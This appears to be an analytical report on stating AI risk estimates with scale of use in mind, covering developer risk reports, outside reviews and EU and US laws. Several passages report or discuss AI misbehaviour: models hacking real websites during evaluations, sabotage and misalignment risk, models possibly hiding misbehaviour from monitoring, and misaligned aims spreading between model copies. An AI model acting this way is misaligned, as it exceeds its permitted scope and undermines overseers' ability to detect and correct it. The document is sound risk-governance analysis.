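Kalra and Paddock, independent researchers at RAND, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The figure comes from applying the rule of three to the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company can therefore have good evidence about injuries long before it has much evidence about deaths.

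The number of crashes can rise even when the rate is better. If Waymo drove 100 times as far at the same rate, it would have about 200 injury claims instead of two, while human drivers would have had about 2,600 over that distance. The change in total claims depends on how many of the driverless miles replace human driving. There would be about 2,400 fewer claims if all of them did, and about 200 more if they were all extra trips. At these rates, the total rises only if fewer than 1 in 13 of the driverless miles replace human driving.

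That calculation needs a rate for the alternative. Car insurers and police forces have collected this rate for human drivers for decades, but there is no comparable rate for the medication assistant because nobody counts how often people get a wrong answer about their medicines from web searches, relatives or a leaflet.

### Why a total can mislead: collective dose

Radiation protection experts have long used totals and also warn about them. One such total is collective dose, the average radiation dose in a group multiplied by the number of people in it, measured in person-sieverts. The sievert measures dose according to the harm it can do. Experts estimate that a dose of 1 sievert, spread over time, adds about 5 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of serious harm, mainly fatal cancer.

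Suppose 10,000 workers each receive 0.1 sieverts, while 100 million members of the public each receive 0.00001 sieverts, about what a person gets from natural background radiation in a day and a half. Each group has a collective dose of 1,000 person-sieverts. Multiplying by 5% gives 50 predicted deaths in each group.

The two predictions rest on very different evidence. Studies of exposed people show a rise in cancer at around 0.1 sieverts. Nobody has measured any effect at a dose 10,000 times smaller, so that prediction relies on the assumption that risk stays proportional to dose, however small. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations underlie most national radiation rules, accepts this assumption as a cautious basis for setting limits. But in its 2007 recommendations, the Commission advises against calculating cancer deaths from trivial doses to large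 populations. It considers collective dose suitable for comparing protective measures, and recommends breaking it down by size of dose, place and time instead of quoting one number.

The warning doesn't apply to every multiplication by a large N. OpenAI's estimate of how often GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with violent crime is more like a count of crashes than a sum of doses, because each flagged reply is a separate event that somebody could read and check. The estimate can be wrong if the grader makes mistakes or the users change, but it doesn't rely on an effect that nobody has observed.

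It does apply when the rate itself is extrapolated. Forecasts of failures too rare to appear in tests extend a straight line far beyond the measurements, much as the radiation estimate extends one down to zero dose. The resulting total may still help decide which safeguard to build first, but it should not be reported as a number of expected victims.

The closest parallel to radiation is harm that builds up gradually. Suppose a study found that people who use a chatbot for two hours a day sleep 30 minutes less. If the loss were proportional to use, one minute would reduce sleep by 15 seconds, and a billion people who each used it for a minute a day would together lose about 4 million hours of sleep a night. But one minute of use may have no effect at all. The number of users is known and the harm per person is a guess, so a developer would do better to report how many people use the chatbot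 heavily.

When failures are well counted but their effects are not, N × p is sound and the warning applies only to the last step, multiplying by s. For example, an estimate of how many ChatGPT users receive a bad reply about suicide could be solid, but an estimate of the resulting deaths would depend on an effect that nobody has measured.

### What these industries have that AI lacks

A failure rate per flight or per mile is useful only if everyone counts the same thing, somebody publishes the total number of flights or miles, and failures are recorded somewhere the operator doesn't control.

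| | Agreed unit | Public count of operation | Compulsory reporting of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Departures and flight hours | Yes | Yes, under an international convention |
| Nuclear power | Reactor-year | Yes | Yes, to national regulators |
| Driverless cars | Mile | Partly, mostly from the companies | Yes in the United States, for specified crashes |
| AI assistants | None | User numbers, when a company chooses to announce them | Only for some serious incidents, under a few recent laws |

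Driverless cars are the most instructive case for AI, because a US federal order has required companies to report specified crashes of automated cars since 2021 but does not require them to report miles driven. If the number of reported crashes grows each year, the reports alone can't show whether the cars are becoming more dangerous or just more common. Companies that offer AI assistants, such as OpenAI, usually announce how many users they have but not how many failures.

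Compulsory reporting is also incomplete. The Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, requires governments to investigate accidents and publish reports. IATA found that only 63% of reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 met this requirement. The share was 78% in North America and lowest in Africa, at 19%. Africa also had the highest accident rate in 2025.

Aviation can count its accidents even without a final report, because a wrecked aircraft is easy to notice. But a patient who takes the wrong dose on an AI assistant's advice may never connect the illness with that advice, and neither may the doctor. Requiring companies to report the failures they know about would reveal the cases that users complained about or filters caught. Estimating the rest would require sampling and checking ordinary conversations, as OpenAI's researchers did.

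## Do AI developers and laws state the scale a risk estimate assumes?

AI developers and laws mostly do not state the scale a risk estimate assumes. The main risk statements that AI developers published in 2026 either rate the chance of a catastrophe in words such as "very low", without stating an amount of use, or give a failure rate per 100,000 turns without the total number of turns. In laws on advanced AI, scale mainly determines which companies are regulated.

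### Ratings in words

Anthropic publishes the most detailed statements. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The new version commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI governance. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says that these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The first one, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), gives its overall conclusions in words:

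| Catastrophic risk | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotaging an important organisation that uses them | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously | Very low |
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

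The FAA uses "extremely improbable" to mean about one failure in a billion flight hours. Without a number like that, one reader could take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 a year and another 1 in a million. Anthropic could fairly reply that there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so an exact figure would look more precise than the evidence allows. A wide range would avoid that problem and still be more informative than "very low".

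Anthropic writes in its February report that the likelihood of sabotage depends on what models can do and how people use them. At one extreme, serious sabotage would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did. At the other, it would be highly plausible if organisations routinely let models carry out significant technical work with very little oversight.

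The risk rating applies mainly to Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic's staff used it heavily, sometimes with no human operator. Anthropic also expected heavy use by the public, major governments and technology companies, including rival AI developers, though it knew less about that use. Anthropic doesn't measure how much the model is used, so a reader can't tell whether the rating would still hold if twice as many agents worked without supervision.

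### Wide use as evidence of safety

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model, Opus 4.6, also rates the risk "very low but not negligible" and uses scale as part of the argument. Customers had used earlier models such as Opus 4.5 so widely, and for such important work, that if one had persistent dangerous goals, there would probably have been some warning. Opus 4.6 is similar to Opus 4.5 in training and capability, so Anthropic thinks it is also very unlikely to have such goals.

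This is a reasonable argument, and the rule of three shows what it assumes about scale. Suppose a model handles N interactions in a period without a serious failure. With 95% confidence, its failure rate is then below about 3/N. If the next period has g times as many interactions, the expected number of failures in it is below

(g × N) × (3/N) = 3g

If a model goes a year without failures and its use stays the same, the upper limit on expected failures the next year is about 3, whether it handled a million interactions or a billion. If use grows fivefold, the limit rises to about 15. Anyone who relies on a record without failures therefore has to say how much use has grown since.

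The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle avoid detection for many months, but considers this very unlikely for models at the current level. It also says the argument can't cover every future model, because the argument depends on a similar predecessor that was not much less capable and gave no early warning.

### What OpenAI and Google state

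According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's original policy. Both companies mainly rate what a model can do. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. Google uses Critical Capability Levels and concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of them.

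A capability rating doesn't change when a model gains a hundred million users. The rating is fine for deciding which safeguards a model needs before release, but it can't show how much risk remains once people are using the model.

OpenAI also publishes numbers, such as the forecast failure rates in its GPT-5.5 system card. These rates have a unit and a known source of conversations, so a reader needs only the number of turns to convert them to totals.

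In August 2026, Anthropic published a second Risk Report. It raised the rating for misalignment, meaning models acting on aims that their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The main statements compare as follows:

| Statement | Claim | Form | Use it assumes | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February Risk Report | Catastrophic risks "very low" or "low" | Phrase | Heavy use inside Anthropic and substantial use outside | The next report, due within six months |
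| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 sabotage report | "Very low but not negligible" | Phrase | Wide use of earlier models without warning signs | A warning sign, or a model very different from its predecessor |
| Anthropic, August Risk Report | Misalignment risk "low" | Phrase | Less use outside Anthropic than inside | The next report, or events after 15 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 system card | Failures per 100,000 turns | Number | The mix of topics in recent ChatGPT conversations | A new model, or a change in what people ask |
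| Google, Gemini 3 Pro report | No Critical Capability Level reached | Phrase | None | New evidence of what the model can do |

The last column is partly inferred, because the companies seldom list the conditions under which a rating would no longer apply. Anthropic has done this more than most. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) sets conditions under which the report's argument would also cover a later model, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about the model Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on what could change the assessment. The rating in that update was "very low, but higher than for previous models", which does not give the size of the increase.

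### Why did "very low" become "low"?

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the new rating along with news that Anthropic had an unreleased model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. A reader could easily conclude that the stronger model had raised the risk, or that more people were using Anthropic's models.

Anthropic gives neither reason. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, it says it raised the rating because it had become less sure of its estimate after companies disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The behaviour of models therefore contributed to the change, but indirectly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the August report as adding that Anthropic's arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

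Incidents can be a good reason to raise a risk estimate, even if the model and the amount of use stay the same. Suppose a company thinks the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 if its safety argument is right and 1 in 100 if the argument is wrong. If it gives the argument a 1% chance of being wrong, the overall risk is about 1 in 5,000. If incidents raise that chance to 10%, the risk rises more than fivefold, to about 1 in 900.

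*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports 141,006 occasions on which a model had unintended access to the internet during an evaluation, with three cases of hacking real websites. If each case came from a single occasion, that is about 2.1 per 100,000. With only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000, or 4 to 62 cases in a million such occasions. This rate is not a guide to ordinary use, because it comes from cybersecurity tests that had gone wrong. But it shows that a developer can sometimes report a rare and serious failure as a number out of a known total.

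Anthropic noticed the three cases only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic's monitoring would detect other misbehaviour. If it wouldn't, clean records are weaker evidence than Anthropic assumes.

The headline of The Next Web's article also gives a count of 133 million contractor chats without biological-weapons filters. If 1 in 10 million of those chats had produced a dangerous answer, there would have been about 13 dangerous answers. The true number may be far lower, because contractors are very different from attackers. Still, Anthropic evidently can count interactions when it investigates a problem.

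### A total made of words

The August report defines risk as a total. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Anthropic defines it as the expected harm from all misaligned behaviour by the models the report covers, after safeguards. These are Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic divides most of this risk into three kinds of misalignment and writes each kind as a product:

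Risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The ratings, in the post's reading, are:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, with observed examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, in many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

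The amount of use affects the third column. Suppose a known kind of misalignment appears in 1 of every million agent tasks and causes $1,000 of damage each time. The expected damage is $10,000 over 10 million tasks and $1 million over a billion. A report about catastrophes could correctly rate both as "low", but readers wouldn't see the hundredfold difference. They also can't multiply "very low" by "somewhat low" to find out whether the result is closer to "low" or "very low".

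Mowshowitz accepts the definition but doubts that it helps much, because nobody knows how to measure the terms and add them up. This is a fair criticism of the formula as a calculation, but the formula may still be useful for showing which claims the conclusion depends on. For instance, several of the ratings depend on the claim that the models can't hide their misbehaviour from Anthropic's checks.

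One of the arguments does depend on scale. Anthropic reasons that use outside the company adds less risk than use inside it, because outside use is probably smaller in volume and more conservative. This is plausible for the covered models, since Model 2 is for internal use only. But it could become false without any change to the models, if Anthropic sold access to Mythos 5 more widely or if customers let it act more freely. Anthropic could make the volume assumption checkable by stating the ratio of outside to inside use. If outside use were a fifth of inside use, for example, readers would know that the volume part of the argument fails once that ratio grows more than fivefold.

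The report's coverage ended on 15 July, about a month before publication. If use of a service doubles every four months, it would have been about 19% higher at publication than on 15 July, and about 240% higher six months after publication.

### Overall and marginal risk

Anthropic rates its risk in two ways. Marginal risk is what its own systems add to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. Anthropic's measure of overall risk, which it calls "absolute" risk, is the level the industry would impose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

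Suppose each of n developers independently has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. A developer makes a difference only in years when no other developer causes one, so its marginal risk is 1% × 0.99^(n − 1) a year.

| Number of developers | Overall risk per year | Marginal risk of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.96% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.83% |

When the industry grows from five to 20 developers, overall risk almost quadruples, while each developer can truthfully report that its marginal risk has fallen.

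The gap can be even larger for misuse, because attackers can switch to another model. Suppose 10 attacks a year would succeed without AI, and 30 succeed when attackers can use any one of five equally helpful models. The industry has added 20 successful attacks. If one developer withdrew its model, attackers would use one of the other four and 30 attacks would still succeed, so each developer's marginal risk is zero. If the industry then grows and attracts more attackers, and 50 attacks succeed, the industry's contribution doubles to 40, but each developer's marginal risk is still zero.

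The marginal figure is useful for deciding whether a single company should pause, because it estimates what the pause would change. A government deciding on rules for every company needs the overall risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why the company separated the two. Its earlier policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

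The argument depends on how completely competitors would replace a developer that paused. If customers and attackers would all move to an equally capable rival, a pause achieves little. If rivals are less capable, or some would also pause, the marginal risk is larger than a simple comparison suggests. Anthropic says the situation it fears had not yet arisen.

Anthropic's "absolute" rating usefully corrects the marginal one, but its definition leaves out scale. It assumes that all developers resemble Anthropic without specifying how many there are or how much people use their models. All three rows of the table above fit the definition, although their overall risk ranges from 1% to 18%. The rating may also understate the overall risk if other developers are less careful than Anthropic.

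### What outside reviewers found missing

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, has reviewed several of these documents. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only one of the four February ratings, the "very low" for automated research. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so the risk that it or a weaker Anthropic model would automate research was very low.

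METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of its tests of this ability, so Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if the 16 were chosen at random, a unanimous answer would be consistent with about 17% of their colleagues disagreeing. They also presumably knew more about their own team's work than about how customers use the model.

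METR also reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and agreed with its rating, partly because the public had used the model for several weeks without a major incident. Such a record is weak evidence against rare failures, though much better evidence against frequent ones. A model that causes two major incidents a year on average has about an 83% chance of causing none in its first five weeks. If use then quadrupled and nothing else changed, it would cause an average of eight a year. By contrast, an incident that happens once a week on average has less than a 1% chance of not happening in five weeks.

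Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a risk that appears only when many copies of a model are running. One copy might adopt a harmful aim during a task and pass it to others, for example through messages or shared notes. Testing a single copy before release would not reveal this, and the size of the problem would depend on how many copies are in contact. Redwood credits Anthropic's risk update on Mythos with discussing the possibility and agrees with most of its analysis. But the update's overall assessments don't refer back to that discussion, so it is unclear whether the discussion influenced the final rating.

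Redwood also finds that Meta's safety report on its model Muse Spark does notably better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card or xAI's card for Grok 4.1, because Meta combines its evidence into an overall assessment of the risk of losing control of the model. However, Meta's report does not mention this kind of spread.

The August report received less outside scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review but had not done so. Mowshowitz thinks it should request one next time.

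### Thresholds that mention use

Anthropic's current policy comes closer to including scale than its ratings do. The table that sets out when a developer should take stronger precautions has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". The entry on misalignment covers AI systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets and can act with some independence. A model could therefore cross this threshold without changing, if an organisation came to rely on it. Anthropic doesn't say how much reliance is enough, so outsiders could not tell when a model had crossed the threshold.

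For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the policy instead recommends that developers provide a strong argument that individual users and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This limits the risk per user, but a tiny risk per user can add up in the same way as a tiny failure rate per interaction. Few people would call an extra 1 in a billion chance a year per user significant, but with a billion such users a catastrophe would be more likely than not in a given year. The real risk comes mostly from a small number of would-be attackers, so it would not rise in proportion to ordinary use. The recommendation would still be clearer if it limited the expected number of attacks as well as the increase per person.

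Other companies' frameworks have the same gap. In December 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues published a study in which they scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored between 8% and 35%, and one that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52%. One of the most common failings was not defining a quantitative risk tolerance, which is a number for the most risk a company would accept.

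A developer that states its risk tolerance and its risk estimate only in words such as "low" can't work out how much use can grow before the risk exceeds what it tolerates. If a developer tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a given disaster per year and estimates the present chance at 1 in 4,000, it can calculate that use can grow about fourfold.

### How the EU AI Act counts users

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The definition of systemic risk mentions a model's reach, and according to a recital, which explains the law but isn't binding, systemic risk increases with both capability and reach.

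In practice, the main test is how much computation went into training. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The European Commission can also designate other models using a list of criteria, two of which concern scale. One is the number of registered end-users. The other is a high impact on the EU's internal market because of the model's reach, which the Act presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

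The figure of 10,000 business users settles only one criterion in a decision that the Commission may or may not take, so a model with 50,000 business users could escape designation and one with 5,000 could receive it. Developers have to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the training test, but no such deadline applies when they gain their 10,000th business user. After designation, a developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act sets no further user threshold that would require a fresh assessment, even if the model grew from 20,000 business users to 2 million.

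The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Providers of these systems must judge that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, is acceptable. The Commission must consider several criteria before it adds new uses to the high-risk list, including how much people use a system or are likely to use it, how many people it could harm, how far they depend on its results and how vulnerable they are. These criteria cover most of exposure and vulnerability, but the Act doesn't require providers to publish figures for any of them.

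### The EU code of practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers of these models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks them to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimate can be a number or a phrase such as "moderate", so Anthropic's ratings would be in an acceptable form.

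The code takes more account of scale than the Act does. It lists the number of business users and end-users among the factors that can contribute to systemic risk. Each developer has to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report that describes how people use the model and are expected to use it, explains why the developer considers the risk acceptable, and states the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

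Developers must also update the report if they have reason to think their justification has been seriously undermined. The code's examples include a material change in how people use the model or connect it to other systems. For the most capable models, an update is generally due at least every six months anyway. The code also lists user access among the possible trigger points for lighter tests between full assessments.

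Growth in use can lead to a new assessment under the code, but the developer decides what counts as material, so one might reassess when its users double and another only when they increase tenfold. The public sees little of these assessments because the full report goes to the AI Office. The code asks for a public summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary need not state the amount of use.

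### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

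A new or modified model is therefore the main trigger for public disclosure. If a developer leaves a model unchanged while its users grow from 10 million to 500 million, the law doesn't require a new published assessment. The framework has to describe the criteria for updating it, and a developer could include growth in use but doesn't have to.

The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most of the harm that grows with use. It covers certain kinds of event, such as help with a biological weapon, that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A medication assistant that harmed 160 people a day in separate incidents would fall outside it. The limit is sensible for a law about disasters, but it lets a developer comply fully without estimating any widespread, small-scale harm.

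New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious safety incidents. It doesn't tie new assessments to growth in use either.

| Rules | Where scale counts | Must the developer publish the assumed scale? | Does growth in use trigger a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reach can help the Commission designate a model | No | No set trigger |
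| EU code of practice | Number of users is a possible source of risk | No, but the AI Office receives a description of use | Yes, if the change is material |
| California | Revenue threshold for the strictest duties | No | Only if the developer chooses it as a criterion |
| New York | Revenue threshold for the strictest duties | No | No |

### A law that does count users

The EU already requires some other online services to report their scale and assess their risks. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines must publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. Once a service reaches 45 million users, the Commission can designate it as very large, and the company must then assess the service's risks to society every year.

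OpenAI has published user figures under this law for ChatGPT's search feature, which averaged about 41 million monthly users in the six months to March 2025 and about 120 million in the six months to September 2025. Growth alone took the feature past the threshold within half a year. The figures count people rather than conversations and cover only one feature, so they are not enough to convert a failure rate into a total number of failures.

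## What would a complete risk statement contain?

A complete risk statement lets a reader work out the total number of failures now and after use has grown. It needs eight parts:

1. A definition of the failure. Without one, nobody else can repeat the count, and a developer can lower the rate by narrowing what it counts.
2. The failure rate, with its range and its source. A rate from hard test prompts can be far above the rate in ordinary use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) has an illustrative calculation for copyright failures. A model fails on about 1% of prompts written to get round its safeguards, and such prompts make up about 1% of real use, which implies about 1 failure in 10,000 interactions. At 80 million interactions a day that is 8,000 failures, but somebody who mistook the test rate for the rate in use would expect 800,000.
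3. The unit and the period. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, recommends stating both. "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" is unclear, because it could refer to any group of people over any length of time.
4. Current use, in the same unit as the rate. A reader can't multiply failures per conversation by a number of users.
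5. The level of use, integration and dependence beyond which the estimate no longer holds. New users bring different questions, and a new connection to other software can remove a human check.
6. The expected total over a stated period. Hospitals and regulators need this number, and most readers won't do the multiplication themselves.
7. One scenario of correlated failure, in which many failures happen together because they share a cause. An average total gives no idea of how bad a bad day could be.
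8. The events that trigger a new estimate. A new model is an obvious one, but smaller changes can matter too. Broadwater found that one of the tested models failed noticeably less often at a higher temperature, a setting that makes replies more random.

### How do people read rates and counts?

Readers can draw different conclusions from the same facts, depending on how a developer presents them. In an experiment reported in *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, 68% of general practitioners said they would take a drug that cut their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%. Only 18% said they would take it when the same effect was described as raising their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. If doctors are this sensitive to framing, other readers probably are too.

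If an AI system's failure rate drops from 10 to 2 per million conversations, its developer can announce that failures fell by 80%, or that the share of conversations without a serious failure rose from 99.999% to 99.9998%. The change sounds large in the first version and negligible in the second, and neither gives most readers a good sense of it. According to *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, people judge the effect of a treatment more accurately when they see the rates with and without it than when they see only the percentage reduction, provided they also know the baseline risk. For an AI system, this means giving the old and new rates side by side.

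Counts cause a different mistake, called denominator neglect, in which readers compare the numbers of cases and ignore how many people they came from. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes an experiment in which participants read that 80 of 800 untreated patients died, compared with 5 of 100 patients given a drug. The drug halved the death rate, from 10% to 5%. But 71% of participants with poor number skills and 25% of those with good number skills overestimated its effect, probably because they compared 5 deaths with 80.

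A risk statement could mislead in the same way. If the assistant produced 100 serious failures a day last year and produces 160 a day now, someone who sees only those counts may conclude that each conversation has become more dangerous, even though the danger per conversation has fallen to a fifth of what it was. The count is still useful to some readers. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* discusses a British health service web page that gives the benefit of breast screening only as about 1,300 lives saved a year. That figure may help a policymaker compare screening programmes, but a woman deciding whether to attend can't tell from it how likely she is to benefit. A risk statement has both kinds of reader, so it needs both the count and the rate.

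Numbers convey risk more accurately than words. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten randomised trials and found that people consistently overestimated the risk of side effects when leaflets described it in words. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* reviews a study of 120 patients in which those who read that a side effect was "rare" put its chance at 18.0% on average, compared with 2.1% for those who saw the number. Even 2.1% was far too high, since "rare" in European leaflets means fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. Ratings such as "very low" probably have the same problem, although the trials tested patients rather than regulators.

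The evidence is less clear on which kind of number works best. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, a review of 80 publications, found signs that people understand frequencies such as "2 in 100" better than percentages. But in a cybersecurity task in *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?*, the share of correct answers was 23.3% with one format and 26.3% with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

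Format also affects how frightening a risk seems. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people rated the same risk about 11 percentage points higher when it was written as "x in 100" than as a percentage, 13 points higher as "x in 1,000" and 30 points higher as "1 in x". The gap for "1 in x" may shrink for smaller risks. The smallest risk the study tested was 0.01%, 50 times larger than 2 in a million, so applying any of these results to AI failures involves some guesswork.

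The best-supported choice is to give every rate as failures per million conversations and to print each total next to the amount of use that produces it. A format like "1 in 500,000" is poor, partly because it seems to alarm people more and partly because a larger denominator means a smaller risk.

### A statement for the medication assistant

The running example can now have a full statement. Suppose that its developer audited 4 million conversations and found eight serious failures, which gives 2 per million. With so few failures, the 95% range is wide, from about 0.9 to 3.9 per million. The statement could read:

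> In September, about 2 of every million conversations with the assistant contained a dangerous answer (95% range 0.9 to 3.9), meaning one that would probably cause an injury needing medical treatment if the user followed it. The figures count answers, not injuries. The estimate comes from 4 million conversations drawn at random from all use. A program screened them, and two pharmacists read every answer it flagged and confirmed eight as dangerous. The range allows for chance but not for dangerous answers that the program missed. People had about 80 million conversations a day with the assistant, so the expected total is about 160 dangerous answers a day (70 to 315). A year earlier, the rate was 10 per million, but there were only 10 million conversations a day, so the total was about 100. At 200 million conversations a day, the expected total would be about 400 (170 to 790). The estimate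 holds up to that level of use, as long as the assistant can only display answers and users can still ask a doctor or pharmacist. It does not cover clinics where the assistant writes prescriptions or has replaced the pharmacist. If a faulty update raised the failure rate a hundredfold for six hours before staff withdrew it, the assistant would give about 4,000 dangerous answers in that time, as many as in 25 ordinary days. The developer will publish a new estimate within six months, or sooner if it changes the model, the filters or the settings, if use passes 200 million conversations a day, or if an audit of the same size finds 16 or more dangerous answers. It will also publish one before it connects the assistant to prescribing software.

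The threshold of 16 failures keeps false alarms rare. If the rate is still 2 per million, an audit of 4 million conversations will find 16 or more failures less than 1% of the time. But if the rate doubled to 4 per million, a single audit would find that many only about half the time, so a developer that wanted to notice a doubling quickly would have to audit more conversations.

The program's mistakes could matter as much as chance. If it missed a fifth of the dangerous answers, the true rate would be 2.5 per million and the total 200 a day. The developer could measure this by planting known dangerous answers among the conversations and counting how many the program flags.

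"Failures fell by 80%" is much shorter, and it is worth comparing what a reader can learn from each:

| Question | "Failures fell by 80%" | The full statement |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the assistant fail? | No answer | About 2 in a million conversations |
| How many failures are there a day? | No answer | About 160 |
| Has the total risen or fallen? | It fell if use grew less than fivefold | It rose from about 100 to about 160 a day |
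| What happens if use grows 2.5 times? | The total grows 2.5 times, from an unknown level | About 400 failures a day |
| When is the claim out of date? | No answer | After six months, or after one of the listed changes |

A reader could also reasonably take the short claim to mean that the number of failures fell by 80%, when in fact it rose by 60%.

The 80% fall in the failure rate is also uncertain. Suppose the developer had audited 4 million conversations a year earlier and found 40 failures, compared with 8 now. Those counts are consistent with a fall of between about 57% and 92%, so the growth in use that would cancel the fall could be anywhere from 2.3-fold to 12-fold. Use grew eightfold, so total failures probably rose, but the audits are also consistent with a decrease.

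Most users will never read six paragraphs, and it isn't clear that reading them would help. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or a set of cards that explained specific risks of chatbots. Half of the card versions were about health. People who saw the cards trusted chatbots less for health information, especially if the cards were about health. But on average they were no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, and only people who already knew more about AI gained confidence.

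The experiment did not compare number formats, so it can't show whether "2 in a million" would work better than "AI can make mistakes". It suggests that users need advice as well as a rate. A short version for them might be: "About 2 in every million conversations contain a dangerous answer. Ask a pharmacist before you change a dose." The full statement is for hospitals, regulators, journalists and companies that build on the assistant.

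### Working backwards from a risk budget

A developer can also do the calculation in reverse. Instead of measuring the failure rate and working out the total, it fixes the largest total it will accept, B, and works out the failure rate that this permits:

Permitted failure rate = B / N

N is the number of interactions in the same period. If B is 100 serious failures a day and N is 200 million conversations a day, the permitted rate is 0.5 per million. The assistant's present rate of 2 per million would have to fall by 75% before use reached that level.

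| Conversations per day | Expected failures per day at 2 per million | Rate permitted by a budget of 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 100 | 2 per million |
| 80 million | 160 | 1.25 per million |
| 200 million | 400 | 0.5 per million |
| 500 million | 1,000 | 0.2 per million |

At 80 million conversations a day, the assistant already exceeds its risk budget. The developer could make it safer, limit its use to 50 million conversations a day, or argue publicly for a larger budget.

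Showing that a system is within its budget gets harder as use grows. If an audit of 4 million conversations found no failures, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.75 per million, which is above the budget of 0.5. To show that the system is within budget, the developer would need 6 million conversations without a failure, or about 20 million with no more than four.

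Some existing proposals set failure budgets that don't tighten as use grows. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a budget per 1,000 requests, with worse failures using up more of it. Its strictest class allows an undetected failure rate of 0.1%. At 80 million requests a day, that would allow 80,000 undetected failures a day, and twice as many if use doubled. But the proposal sensibly requires an organisation to choose the budget before it chooses the model, because the choice is "a business and legal decision, not a technical one". A team that has already picked a model will be tempted to set a budget that the model can meet.

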